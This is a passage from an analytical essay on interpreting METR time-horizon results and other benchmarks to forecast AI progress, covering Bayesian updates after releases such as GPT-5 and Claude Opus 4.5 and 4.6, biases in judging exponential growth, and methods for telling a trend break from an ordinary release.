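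P(S) = P(S | E) × P(E) + P(S | not E) × P(not E).

The right-hand side is the average of the forecaster's possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is. Since this average equals the present probability, the possible changes, weighted the same way, must average to zero. For example, a forecaster might give the steady pace a 70% probability and the fast pace 30%, and think a low score has a 70% chance on the steady pace and a 30% chance on the fast one. A low score then has a 58% chance overall and would raise the probability of the steady pace to about 84.5%. A high score has a 42% chance and would lower it to 50%. The rise is smaller than the fall but more likely, and their weighted average is zero.

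The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives an example of people breaking the rule. Friedrich Spee, who heard the confessions of accused witches, saw that accusers treated both fleeing and staying as proof of a woman's guilt. It would be much the same mistake to take a big jump in AI scores as proof of runaway progress and a small one as proof that companies are hiding their best models. The rule also means that a forecaster who expects the next release to shorten their timelines on average should shorten them now.

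### The GPT-5 calculation

METR had measured o3's time horizon at 1 hour 32 minutes, and GPT-5 came out 3.7 months after o3.

| | Doublings since o3 | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Steady pace | 0.53 | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Fast pace | 1.06 | 3 hours 11 minutes |
| METR's measurement | 0.57 | 2 hours 17 minutes |

The measurement is only four minutes above the steady prediction, but that alone doesn't give the likelihood ratio. The forecaster also needs to know how often a model would land this low if the fast pace were true. Assuming that results scatter around the prediction in a bell curve, the likelihood is proportional to

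exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²),

where x is the measured number of doublings, μ is the predicted number, and σ is the noise, meaning the typical distance between a correct prediction and the result. With noise of half a doubling, this comes to 0.996 for the steady pace and 0.628 for the fast one. The ratio is 1.59, which raises the odds from 2.33 to 3.70 and the probability of the steady pace from 70% to 79%.

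Half a doubling is a reasonable guess for the noise. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5, from 68 to 281 minutes, spans about two doublings, and such an interval is about four times as wide as the typical error. Some of that error cancels when both models attempt the same tasks. On the other hand, models differ from the trend for real reasons too, such as their size and what the company trained them to do. The answer depends heavily on this guess:

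| Noise, in doublings | Likelihood ratio | Steady pace, from 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.3 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 79% |
| 1 | 1.1 | 72% |

The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, so doubling σ cuts it to a quarter. If σ is one full doubling of the time horizon, GPT-5's result barely justified changing a forecast. People could have accepted every number in METR's announcement and still disagreed about what GPT-5 showed, only because they assumed different amounts of noise.

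The mere fact that GPT-5 beat o3 was even weaker evidence. With noise of half a doubling, GPT-5 had an 85% chance of scoring higher than o3 if the steady pace was right and a 98% chance if the fast one was. Someone who learned only that it had set a record should have lowered their probability for the steady pace from 70% to 67%.

### Why a result on trend is still evidence

The calculation can go badly wrong with only two hypotheses. If GPT-5 had scored 46 minutes, half of o3's horizon, the probability of the steady pace would have risen to 99%, because that result would have been even less likely under the fast pace. A forecaster also needs a hypothesis that progress has stalled.

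Suppose the forecaster starts with 60% on the steady pace, 20% on the fast one and 20% on no progress since o3. After GPT-5's result, these probabilities become about 72%, 15% and 13%. Both extremes become less likely, and the average expected pace hardly changes. A reader of Wildeford's post on GPT-5 made the general point that a result on trend should mostly narrow the range of forecasts and leave the average about where it was.

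Whether a result on trend narrows the forecast range on both sides depends on what the forecaster expected beforehand. Someone who gave no weight to a stall but a lot to very fast progress should now expect slower progress than before, while someone who had feared a plateau should expect faster progress. Two people can correctly revise their forecasts in opposite directions after the same result.

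On METR's January 2026 task suite, GPT-5's gain over o3 was 0.82 doublings, slightly closer to the fast prediction than to the steady one. With this figure, the forecaster's probability for the steady pace goes from 70% to 69%, rather than to 79%. The 79% was a correct conclusion from the numbers available in August, but a different selection of tasks was enough to remove the evidence against the fast pace.

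A similar error is possible without a new suite. Commenters in tdko's discussion pointed out that GPT-5 would have reached 2 hours 41 minutes without spurious failures caused by faulty tasks. Comparing that figure with o3's uncorrected 1 hour 32 minutes would also eliminate the update. But faulty tasks affect other models too, so a correction has to apply to both models in the comparison. When METR removed seven faulty tasks in its evaluation of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the horizons of that model and GPT-5 both rose by about 28%.

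### What people concluded from GPT-5

Many people took the release of GPT-5 as evidence that progress was ending. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* collected first-day reactions. François Fleuret of Meta saw "the plateau", and the AI critic Gary Marcus saw "diminishing returns". The newsletter's author had called the release "surprisingly incremental" but admitted a day later that he had been too hasty.

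GPT-5 was weak evidence for these conclusions about whether making models bigger still works, because it was not a much bigger model. Rohan Pandey, who worked on it, said that each step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more computing power in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and that GPT-5 did not. If OpenAI did not try a large scale-up, GPT-5's result was about equally likely whether or not scale-ups still work, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

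One could reasonably reply that OpenAI had two years and a great deal of money, so the lack of a bigger model may itself show that building one was no longer worthwhile. Greenblatt accepted a version of this argument. He thought GPT-5 probably was not built on a much better pretrained model, which suggested that OpenAI expected more from reinforcement learning. This is evidence about which methods companies prefer, but much weaker evidence about the overall pace of progress, which can stay the same after companies switch methods.

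The early view that GPT-5 was a disappointment spread even though the model fit the existing exponential on METR's chart. A week later, Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had suggested the world might be in a "best case scenario for AI", with leading models clustering at similar scores. Nearly a year later, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) described the model as "bang on" the trend but a massive flop in the public imagination.

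Experts disagreed about whether GPT-5 was above or below the trend, probably because they used different baselines. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, called it "somewhat above-trend", while Wildeford's forecast put it slightly below. A line fitted to models since 2019 gives a lower forecast for August 2025 than one fitted to recent models, so calling a model "on trend" tells readers little unless they know which line was used.

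The participants in tdko's discussion considered a narrower question, whether GPT-5 fit the AI 2027 scenario. GPT-5's horizon at 80% reliability was 25 minutes, and the scenario's published curve showed 4 hours by the end of 2025. Reaching 4 hours would have taken more than three doublings in under five months, or almost two if the horizon was really 65 minutes, the top of METR's 95% interval. GPT-5's result was therefore strong evidence against the curve, and by April 2026 the 80% horizon had reached only about 3 hours. One of the scenario's authors replied that the curve was a simplified version of their model and that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the original, but he agreed that progress was slower than in the scenario.

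A later comment in the same discussion drew a stronger conclusion from less evidence. In October, METR measured a time horizon of 1 hour 53 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, slightly shorter than GPT-5's. The commenter took this as support for his view that growth would soon level off. He wrote that the faster exponential some people expected had not held up, though he acknowledged that this was only one data point. Another participant objected that Sonnet was not Anthropic's largest model type and that a stronger Opus might be coming. Claude Opus 4.5 came out the next month with a horizon of almost 5 hours.

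### Greenblatt's forecast and revision

A few weeks before GPT-5's release, Greenblatt wrote that he expected it to have a time horizon of 2 hours 45 minutes. He had extended o3's result at a four-month doubling time, which gave 3 hours, then lowered the estimate slightly because of early reports and disappointing results from Claude Opus 4. He wrote that he would change his mind if the horizon was above 6 hours, which would mean that progress in 2025 had been fast and would probably stay fast, or if it was below the trend, which would be a strong argument against a speed-up from reinforcement learning. He recognized that a result below the trend would be harder to detect than one above 6 hours, because METR could easily tell 6 hours from 3 but could hardly tell 3 from 2.

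GPT-5 came in about a month behind his forecast. Later in August, he lowered his probability that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 to 15%, from 25% at the beginning of the year. For the start of 2033, he lowered it from 50% to 45%.

Greenblatt's decision to lengthen his timelines so much over a one-month shortfall makes sense because he had begun the year thinking that an 8-hour horizon by August was plausible. GPT-5's result hardly helps distinguish a seven-month doubling time from a three-and-a-half-month one, but it is strong evidence for either over a path that reached 8 hours by August. With noise of half a doubling, the result was hundreds of times more likely on the steady pace than on the 8-hour path, and with noise of a full doubling, it was still about five times more likely.

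A reader of Redwood Research, the AI safety organization where Greenblatt works, asked whether he was overreacting to one model, since OpenAI might have been aiming for the smallest model that could match its competitors or trying to undercut Anthropic's prices. Greenblatt answered that most of the revision came from other things he had learned during the year, and that GPT-5's release had only prompted him to write them up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had already fallen short of the very fast scenario, which is why his forecast for GPT-5 was under 3 hours.

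The size of the revision supports his answer. Lowering the chance of automation by 2029 from 25% to 15% implies a likelihood ratio of only about 1.9 for everything he had seen in eight months, and lowering the chance for 2033 from 50% to 45% implies only about 1.2. The 2033 forecast moved less partly because the evidence pointed both ways. The lack of a leap made automation by 2029 less likely, but steady progress since GPT-4 also made an early plateau less likely, which partly offset the drop in the 2033 forecast.

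In August 2025 he expected doublings to take about 170 days over the next two years. By April 2026 he had changed his mind about the pace. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he put the doubling time for 2025 at roughly 3.5 months, or about 105 days, and raised his probability of automation by the end of 2028 to perhaps 26%, or 30% on a slightly weaker definition. Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both performed well above his expectations. He did not consider that much of an update by itself, but the next models exceeded his expectations again. He had also seen AI agents complete software projects that would take people months.

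His estimate for the end of 2028 therefore ended up about where it had started. This does not show that the August revision was a mistake, because evidence is sometimes misleading, and a forecaster who responds to it properly will then move away from the truth. The better criticism is that METR's measurements were too noisy in August to rule out a doubling time of three to four months, but his 170-day estimate gave that pace only a small chance.

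### When forecasts drift in one direction

A rational forecast can be more likely to move in one direction than the other, even though its changes must average to zero. Lewis (2023) explains why in *Rational predictions often update predictably*. A forecaster may expect many small moves one way as long as rarer, larger moves the other way balance them, so a forecast that creeps steadily in one direction is not necessarily faulty.

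Questions with a deadline are the simplest case. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that some event will happen within a year, and that it is equally likely to happen in any month if it has not happened yet. After one month without the event, the forecast should fall to 47%. The chance of such a month is about 94%, so the forecast will probably fall. But there is a 6% chance that the event happens and the forecast jumps to 100%, so the average is still 50%. Forecasts that an AI will pass some milestone by December behave roughly like this, falling a little each week without a release and jumping when one arrives.

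Drift also occurs without a deadline. Lewis gives the example of the 2022 French presidential election, in which forecasters in January gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of winning. If he is the favorite, the next piece of news is more likely to be good for him than bad. Good news might raise the forecast to 63%, and bad news, being more surprising, might lower it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, these changes cancel out on average. Similarly, in the example with the 70% prior, the forecaster had a 58% chance of becoming more confident in the steady pace.

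Sluggish updating means changing a forecast by less than the evidence warrants. If a low score should move a forecaster from 70% to 84.5% but they move only to 77%, they will tend to keep raising the forecast later as they gradually absorb the old evidence. This looks like rational drift to an observer, but no rare, large drops balance the rises, so the average change is above zero.

A crowd's average forecast can change slowly even if its members update promptly. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* describes a question on which a few more people each day predicted 10%. The site's average fell only gradually because it still included older, higher predictions.

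Telling drift from sluggishness takes a long record. Lewis suggests checking whether events that a forecaster rates at 80% happen about 80% of the time, and whether their later forecasts on a question are more underconfident than their first ones. He suspects that weaker forecasters more often have the opposite problem and overreact to recent news, and there is some evidence for that. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compared movement, the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, with the fall in uncertainty, where uncertainty is p(1 − p). For a rational forecaster, the two should be equal on average, because people should change their minds only as much as they learn. Among more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, movement was 20% too high.

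One reversal proves little under the same test. Greenblatt's path from 25% to 15% and back to 26% has a movement of about 0.02, and his uncertainty did not fall. But Augenblick and Rabin calculate that movement on a single question starting at 50% must exceed 2.69 to reject rationality. A forecaster would have to swing between extremes several times to reach that.

Drift does not justify forecasts of AI progress that are repeatedly too low, because results should exceed a forecaster's median about half the time, whatever the shape of their range. A long run of results above the median therefore suggests a real error, unless the results share a cause, as many AI results since 2021 do.

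### What to do after a release

The first step is to find a forecast that someone wrote down before the result and that covers the same version of the test. If there isn't one, a trend line fitted only to earlier models is an acceptable substitute.

The next measure is the gap from trend, in months. Greenblatt forecast 165 minutes for GPT-5, and the result was 137 minutes, or 0.27 doublings short. At his four-month doubling time, GPT-5 was about a month behind the forecast. Measured from o3 with a seven-month doubling time, it was about ten days early.

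The next step is to compare the gap with the prediction interval. GPT-5's result was well inside Wildeford's 90% interval. A result inside the interval can still shift the odds between hypotheses, as the calculation for GPT-5 showed, but it isn't a reason to discard the forecast. If a result falls inside the intervals of two competing forecasts, it provides little evidence for choosing between them.

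In November 2025, METR measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which lay between the predictions of the seven-month and four-month trends and inside the 95% intervals of both. METR called the model on trend and projected from its data on OpenAI's models that they would reach at most about 13.5 hours by April 2026. It warned that a breakthrough or a large increase in computing power could break the trend. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached that limit by February, though on a newer task suite.

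Codex-Max also shows why a calculated probability shouldn't be taken too literally. Starting again from o3, with a 70% prior and the same noise, the calculation gives the steady pace a 98% probability after Codex-Max's result. Five days later, Anthropic released Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same suite, and using its result instead gives 62%. The pace of AI didn't change in those five days. The assumed noise of half a doubling was too small to cover the differences between companies and the timing of their releases, and the true pace may have been between the two hypotheses.

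Other benchmarks provide a check on a single odd measurement. For GPT-5, their results mostly agreed with METR's. Wildeford found that it trailed Claude Opus 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified, advanced on FrontierMath in line with the trend, and failed to beat Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles. Epoch AI found that GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, while GPT-4's had been 36 times GPT-3's. Both gains work out to a doubling time of a little over six months. None of these results looked like a leap or a stall. But the benchmarks test the same model on overlapping skills, so a forecaster who multiplied their likelihood ratios would count much of the evidence several times.

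Only then is it time to revise the forecast, and the level, the slope and the practical importance need separate answers.

The level is how capable the best model is now. Both the forecast and the measurement are uncertain, so the best estimate of the level lies between them on a logarithmic scale, closer to the more reliable one. If Greenblatt's forecast and METR's measurement were equally reliable, GPT-5's horizon was about two and a half hours.

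A single result usually has less effect on the slope, which is the pace of progress. Raising the probability of the steady pace from 70% to 79% lowers the average number of doublings expected over the next year from 2.23 to 2.08. This reduces the central forecast for the following summer by about 10%, much less than the talk of a plateau implied. A run of results on the same side of the trend would justify a larger change.

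Practical importance needs its own evidence, because usefulness does not rise in step with scores. METR noted that agents able to solve hour-long coding problems could still make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party. Usefulness can also rise suddenly while scores stay on trend. Opus 4.5 was close to the pace of the other leading models of 2025, yet Wiblin describes tens of thousands of programmers finding that December that they could finally hand it whole projects. He thinks the chance of a mistake at each step had fallen far enough that delegating a well-specified task was faster than doing it oneself. A forecaster could have predicted Opus 4.5's score quite well and still been surprised by how many people started using it.

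## Why ordinary releases are taken for surprises

A model that matches the trend can still feel like a shock or a letdown. Hardly anyone has tested how people judge AI releases, so the best evidence on why this happens comes from experiments about pollution and epidemics. The evidence about AI is mostly what a few people happened to write before and after a launch.

### Underestimating exponential growth

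Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate something that keeps multiplying. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked for an intuitive guess at its value five years later. The correct answer was about 25,000. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) reports that in some versions, 90% of the guesses were less than half the correct value, and two-thirds were less than a tenth of it.

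The numbers in the experiment did not exactly follow an exponential curve, and real pollution need not grow exponentially, so a low guess was not necessarily a mistake. Later experiments mostly avoid this problem by stating the growth rate. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele told 116 Swiss university students that a country had 974 infections, growing by 26% a day, and asked how many it would have after 30 days (*Intuition and exponential growth*, 2021). The correct answer was about a million. The median answer was 15,000, and 90% of the students guessed too low.

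The students did even worse when asked about a change in the growth rate. Schonger and Sele asked how many infections the country would avoid by slowing growth from 26% a day to 9%. The correct answer was about 986,000, but the median answer was 8,600. The equivalent mistake in AI would be to accept that the doubling time has fallen from seven months to four but underestimate how much that changes next year's forecast.

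People misjudge exponential growth in different ways. When researchers asked participants in one experiment how they had reached their answers, about a third had multiplied the growth rate by the number of periods, as if growth were linear. Others seem to use the right rule but with a growth factor that is far too small.

Frequent results can also make growth harder to see. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports an experiment in which 128 psychology students saw the same growth with three, five or seven data points. For example, some saw 3, 20 and 148, and others saw 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76 and 148. Students who saw three points gave estimates about three times as high as those who saw seven, probably because the jumps between points looked larger. AI companies now release models every few weeks, which might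 make progress look slower in the same way, though nobody has tested this.

For AI, the error from linear thinking depends mainly on how far ahead people are looking. A straight line through the time horizons of the four frontier models from 2025 gives 6.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 9 hours for the exponential fit. For a model released a year after Opus 4.5, the straight line gives 11 hours and the exponential gives 49. METR's results for November 2026 are around a working week, much closer to the exponential figure. Linear thinking can therefore explain a good deal of the surprise at a year of progress, but little of the surprise at the next release.

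The bias also explains the general public's surprise better than that of specialists, who know that time horizons double. Cotra's January 2026 forecast was too low because she used an outdated doubling time, not because she assumed linear growth.

### Comparing with the last model

Most people have no forecast in mind when a company releases a model, so they compare it with the one they used the week before. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, the software developer Manton Reece (2026) wrote that small steps are hard to notice when models are already very good. He expected the next big advance to be a new app rather than a new model.

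He may well have been right about that one step. But if time horizons double every 3.6 months and a company releases a model every five weeks, each model's time horizon is only about 25% longer than its predecessor's. Someone who compares each release only with the last could find every one unimpressive, even though time horizons grow roughly tenfold in a year.

Some general evidence suggests that people dismiss partial improvement. In *Pro and Con*, Kevin Lewis (2022) summarizes 14 experiments by the psychologist Ed O'Brien with more than 10,000 adults. Participants tended to dismiss improvements that fell short of completely fixing a problem, and to treat better and worse performers as the same. People might likewise dismiss a model that makes half as many mistakes as its predecessor. The comparison is loose, though, because participants were judging efforts to reform, not the quality of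 a product.

People can also misjudge growth they just lived through. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans to recall the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. Respondents overestimated the number for the first three days and underestimated it for the last two, so they remembered 46% less growth than had occurred. If people similarly remember last year's models as better than they were, they will underestimate how much AI has improved since.

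### Forgetting what one expected

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to believe that one expected it or that it was easy to predict. Psychologists have documented it since the 1970s, but there seems to be no study of it for AI releases. It probably makes releases seem less surprising in retrospect. Someone who was shocked by a release but later believes they saw it coming has no reason to improve their forecasts.

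The programmer Simon Willison used a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 for two days, and it did most of the work on a large revision of one of his software projects. When the preview expired, he went back to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace. Willison (2025) wrote on the day of the release, in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, that he was not confident this work had shown a meaningful difference between the two models.

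Six weeks later, Willison (2026) described Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as an inflection point. By May, Fowler (2026) was calling November 2025 an important point in the history of programming with AI in *November Inflection*. Both writers placed GPT-5.2 in November, although OpenAI released it in December. Anyone who read only these later posts would think the leap had been obvious when the models were released.

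By January, Willison had used the models for much longer, and he had warned in his first post that his tests might be too easy, so his change of view is not a clear case of hindsight bias. But we can see the change only because he published his first verdict at the time.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and the headline figure

A single number can leave out a lot about a model's performance. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. Its estimated time horizon was only 59 minutes because it solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours, which lowered the fitted curve.

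METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5, published on December 19, 2025, was more than two hours above the previous record. A commenter on LessWrong argued that people were changing their views too much because of this one figure. He measured how quickly Anthropic's Sonnet models improved from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, assumed the larger Opus models would improve at the same rate from Opus 4, and calculated how far ahead of schedule Opus 4.5 was on each measure.

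| Measure | Opus 4.5 compared with the expected date |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.3 months ahead |
| SWE-bench, with basic tools | About a week behind |
| Average success on METR's tasks | 2.4 months ahead |
| 80% time horizon | About 1 month behind |
| 50% time horizon | 4.5 months ahead |

The outlier was the 50% time horizon, which was also the number people were discussing. If Opus 4.5 was 1.3 months ahead, its horizon should have been about 200 minutes, not 289. METR's 95% interval went as low as 109 minutes, so an error of that size was quite possible.

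The commenter's method was crude because it used one pair of Sonnet models to set the expected rate. But his conclusion gained some support when METR changed its task suite, and most of what had looked surprising about Opus 4.5's score disappeared. On the original suite, a seven-month doubling time starting from GPT-5 predicts 196 minutes for Opus 4.5. METR measured 289 minutes, nearly four months ahead of that trend. On the January 2026 suite, the same calculation predicts 306 minutes, and METR measured 320, only two weeks ahead. Against a four-month doubling time, Opus 4.5 was more than a month behind on the newer suite.

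### Claude Opus 4.6 and measurement error

Extending the trend from Opus 4.5 gave 6.4 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 with a seven-month doubling time and 7.7 hours with a four-month one. The poll on X before METR's announcement averaged 7.9 hours.

METR first estimated 14.5 hours on February 20, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. In March, it corrected this to about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. The table compares the poll with both estimates and with the alternatives in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). It uses a four-month doubling time to convert each gap into months.

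| Estimate for Opus 4.6 | Time horizon | Gap from the poll |
|---|---|---|
| First published | 14.5 hours | 3.5 months ahead |
| After the correction | 12 hours | 2.4 months ahead |
| If it had passed every task under 15 minutes | 9 hours | 3 weeks ahead |
| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7.6 hours | About a week behind |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 2 weeks behind |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5.3 hours | 2.3 months behind |

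The correction alone removed almost a third of the gap. The remaining gap of about 0.6 doublings was no larger than an ordinary measurement error. If errors below METR's estimate follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the lower end of the interval implies a standard error of about 0.6 doublings.

The lower figures are not necessarily the right ones. The people in the poll were predicting what METR would publish by its usual method, and by that standard their forecasts were too low. METR stresses that the noise adjustment is very uncertain, and the true value could also be higher than the estimate, since the interval extended up to 66 hours. The measurement was compatible with both an ordinary release and an astonishing one.

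Many people reacted as if it could. Coast FM quotes a METR researcher who told old college friends he now felt "very confident" that the future would be "totally insane and chaotic." His colleague Joel Becker sounded more cautious about the chart and said METR was increasingly nervous about the measurements it was publishing.

The same report gave the usual pace as a doubling roughly every seven months and presented the new result as a sign that the trend was speeding up. But METR had already estimated in a January update that the doubling time for models since 2023 was about four months. Readers who knew only the older figure saw a sudden acceleration in February, although most of it had been in METR's data for some time.

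### Reacting too much and too little

The opposite mistake is to treat steady progress as a stall, as many people did with GPT-5. A 2025 LessWrong post, *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, argued that the trend line had too few points to support short timelines and that models without extended reasoning had stopped improving at tasks of a few minutes. Its author wrote in the comments that progress seemed to have been slowing for a couple of years and would stall if that continued.

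Some of these objections were reasonable. The line had few points, and a forecast of human-level AI needs much more than a chart of software tasks. But the claim of a slowdown rested partly on the author's impression that chatbots weren't becoming more useful to him. He had also written that he would change his mind if METR's results held up, and in 2026 he added a note to the top of the post saying "It looks like I was wrong!"

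Another LessWrong user had bet that time horizons would level off before reaching 8 hours. After METR's result for Opus 4.5, he wrote that he would probably lose. That result now looks fairly ordinary, but he was right to change his mind, because METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 passed 8 hours two months later.

Research on how people revise their beliefs suggests why both mistakes might be common. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people usually revise their beliefs in the right direction, but too much after weak evidence and too little after strong evidence. The pattern appeared in laboratory experiments, sports betting and financial markets.

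One release is normally weak evidence about the pace of AI progress, while a year of releases is much stronger evidence. People who behave as Augenblick and colleagues describe would get too excited about each launch and still be slow to give up the seven-month rule. That pattern fits what happened around Opus 4.6 quite well.

People's reactions may also depend on the question they ask themselves. In experiments reported in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022), participants reacted too little when they inferred the underlying situation and too much when they predicted future outcomes from the same information. The same person might therefore overreact to a release when guessing the next model's score and underreact when estimating the doubling time. Neither team studied AI, so these explanations are plausible but still need testing.

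### New uses that a trend line does not predict

People surprised by a release may be reacting to something they can now do for the first time, rather than to benchmark scores. In January 2026, Willison wrote that models had become "incrementally better" but had crossed an "invisible capability line", beyond which many harder programming problems suddenly became solvable. Fowler reports that he wrote his last lines of code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades of programming. LeadDev quotes the newsletter writer Gergely Orosz, who called the models of November and December "the tipping point".

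A simple calculation shows how a smooth gain can have this effect. Suppose a job takes a programmer 60 minutes by hand. Giving it to a model takes 20 minutes of writing instructions and checking the result, and if the model fails, the programmer still has to do the job. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average time is

20 + 60 × (1 − p) minutes.

Delegating saves time only if the model succeeds more than one-third of the time. At a 30% success rate, delegating takes 62 minutes on average, so the programmer does the 60-minute job by hand. At 40%, it takes 56 minutes, so the programmer starts to delegate. If many programmers have similar jobs, they may all switch within a few weeks, although each saves only four minutes per job at first.

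A forecast of benchmark scores can't predict this moment unless someone has measured the break-even point beforehand, and that point differs from job to job. One programmer with a million-line codebase wrote that Opus 4.5 had made it worthwhile to use AI agents for 80 to 90% of his code changes, in reply to someone who had noticed basically no change since August. These are personal reports, mostly from people who enjoy trying new tools, but there are enough of them that something probably did change for many programmers that winter.

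People who were surprised in early 2026 also had evidence that did not depend on METR's fitted curve. Cotra pointed to the very long tasks that Opus 4.6 had solved, four of them reliably. AI agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler, which turns C code into instructions a computer can run. The results were imperfect, but such projects would take a person weeks or months.

Anyone who still expected time horizons to double every seven months was right to be surprised, as was anyone who had not expected agents to finish projects of that size. There was less reason to conclude that progress had suddenly become much faster in February, and METR's November results have not supported that conclusion.

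### Remedies

The best-supported remedy is to describe growth by its doubling time. Schonger and Sele gave another 111 students the same epidemic but told them that infections doubled every three days, or 26% growth a day. The median answer rose from 15,000 to 256,000, and the share of students who guessed too low fell from 90% to 67%. For an epidemic growing by 9% a day, the share fell from 65% to 41%. METR already reports doubling times, so the main improvement available in describing AI progress is to quote the current one.

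It also helps to work through the doublings one at a time. Lammers and colleagues told Americans how many coronavirus cases the country had and that the number was doubling every three days, then asked them to estimate the number 15 days later. People who first wrote down an estimate for each three-day step gave final answers 173% higher than people who answered at once. In the 1975 pollution experiment, year-by-year estimates had not helped. The steps may have helped in the coronavirus study because they matched the doubling time, so people only had to double the last number. For a 40-hour time horizon that doubles every four months, the steps over a year would be 80, 160 and 320 hours.

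Warning people about the bias has given less clear results. Lammers and colleagues found that a short warning partly corrected people's estimates of recent growth, but the warning also stated the doubling time, which may explain much of the improvement. Awareness of the bias is not enough to prevent it. Among the students who were given growth rates, 83% thought that most other participants had guessed too low, yet 90% guessed too low themselves on the faster epidemic.

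Logarithmic charts help with prediction. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of several imaginary outbreaks and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. Estimates were more accurate with a logarithmic scale than with a linear one when growth averaged 31 or 34% a day. For faster growth, the logarithmic scale was consistently better only than linear charts with an axis stretched to fit a much larger outbreak. In a study of 521 people, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, also found that a logarithmic scale reduced the bias.

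People make more mistakes when they describe what a logarithmic chart shows than when they describe a linear one. The editorial *Highlights in psychology* summarizes an experiment in which a short mathematics lesson reduced the problems with both scales. METR's logarithmic chart is a good choice for forecasting, but it needs a sentence of explanation when a newspaper prints it.

Presenting exponential growth as a series of falling numbers can also help. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar found that people made considerably smaller errors with falling numbers than with rising ones. For AI, one might chart the falling price of a fixed level of performance, though nobody seems to have tried this as a remedy.

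Teichman and Zamir report that prizes of up to $75 for accurate answers made no difference, and that people told to use a calculator or pencil and paper did no better than people forbidden to. People did become very accurate when they made 100 predictions in a row and saw the correct answer after each one. AI forecasters get much slower feedback, since a new result arrives only every few weeks or months, and METR sometimes revises it afterwards.

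None of these experiments involved AI, and it is unknown whether written forecasts, prediction intervals or checks against several benchmarks lead people to react more sensibly to a release. Even so, a written forecast takes little effort and lets people check later what someone expected. In April 2026, for example, Donahue (2026) published an estimate of 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, before METR had measured the model.

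Willison recommends keeping a list of tasks that current models fail and trying them on each new model to notice new practical uses. He admitted he had let his own list run out by the time Opus 4.5 arrived. He would also like AI companies to publish examples of prompts that their previous model failed and the new one handles. This method is untested too, and it can mislead. A model may fail once at a task it would complete half the time, so the new model's success is weak evidence of improvement unless the old model gets another try.

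## Telling a trend break from an ordinary release

A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress. A very high score on release day looks much the same whether progress has sped up or the model is a one-off. Forecasters need later models and other measures to tell the difference, and they should choose the date of the supposed break before looking at the results.

### A one-off, a step or a new slope

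Suppose a model comes out four months ahead of the trend. The result may be a one-off, perhaps because the measurement overestimated the model's ability, and the next model will be back on the old trend line. The model's developer may instead have made a one-time improvement, such as learning to train a larger model, in which case later models will keep the four-month lead but not extend it. Or the pace of progress may have doubled four months before the release, in which case the lead will grow by a month every month.

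| Months after the surprising model | Gap if it was a one-off | Gap after a step | Gap if the pace doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 3 | 0 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 6 | 0 | 4 months | 10 months |
| 12 | 0 | 4 months | 16 months |

Noise makes the columns harder to tell apart. If individual results typically stray from the trend by two months, a three-month difference between a step and a doubled pace could easily be chance. After six months, the difference is six months, and two or three releases should be enough to see it. Several releases in the same month would help estimate the level more precisely but would help little in estimating the slope.

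A bent line always fits past results at least as well as a straight one, because the forecaster can put the bend wherever it most improves the fit. A break date chosen after the fact is therefore unreliable. Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data, using software that searched for the best break date and reported an acceleration if the slope had at least doubled. With moderate noise, it detected a real doubling within two to three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that contained none, and in up to 54% under some conditions.

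If the pace doubled in one period out of ten and the software caught every doubling, only about 23% of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study. Requiring a full doubling can also be too strict. In the real data, that rule would have missed the April 2024 break, which had a slope ratio of 1.95 and which later models confirmed.

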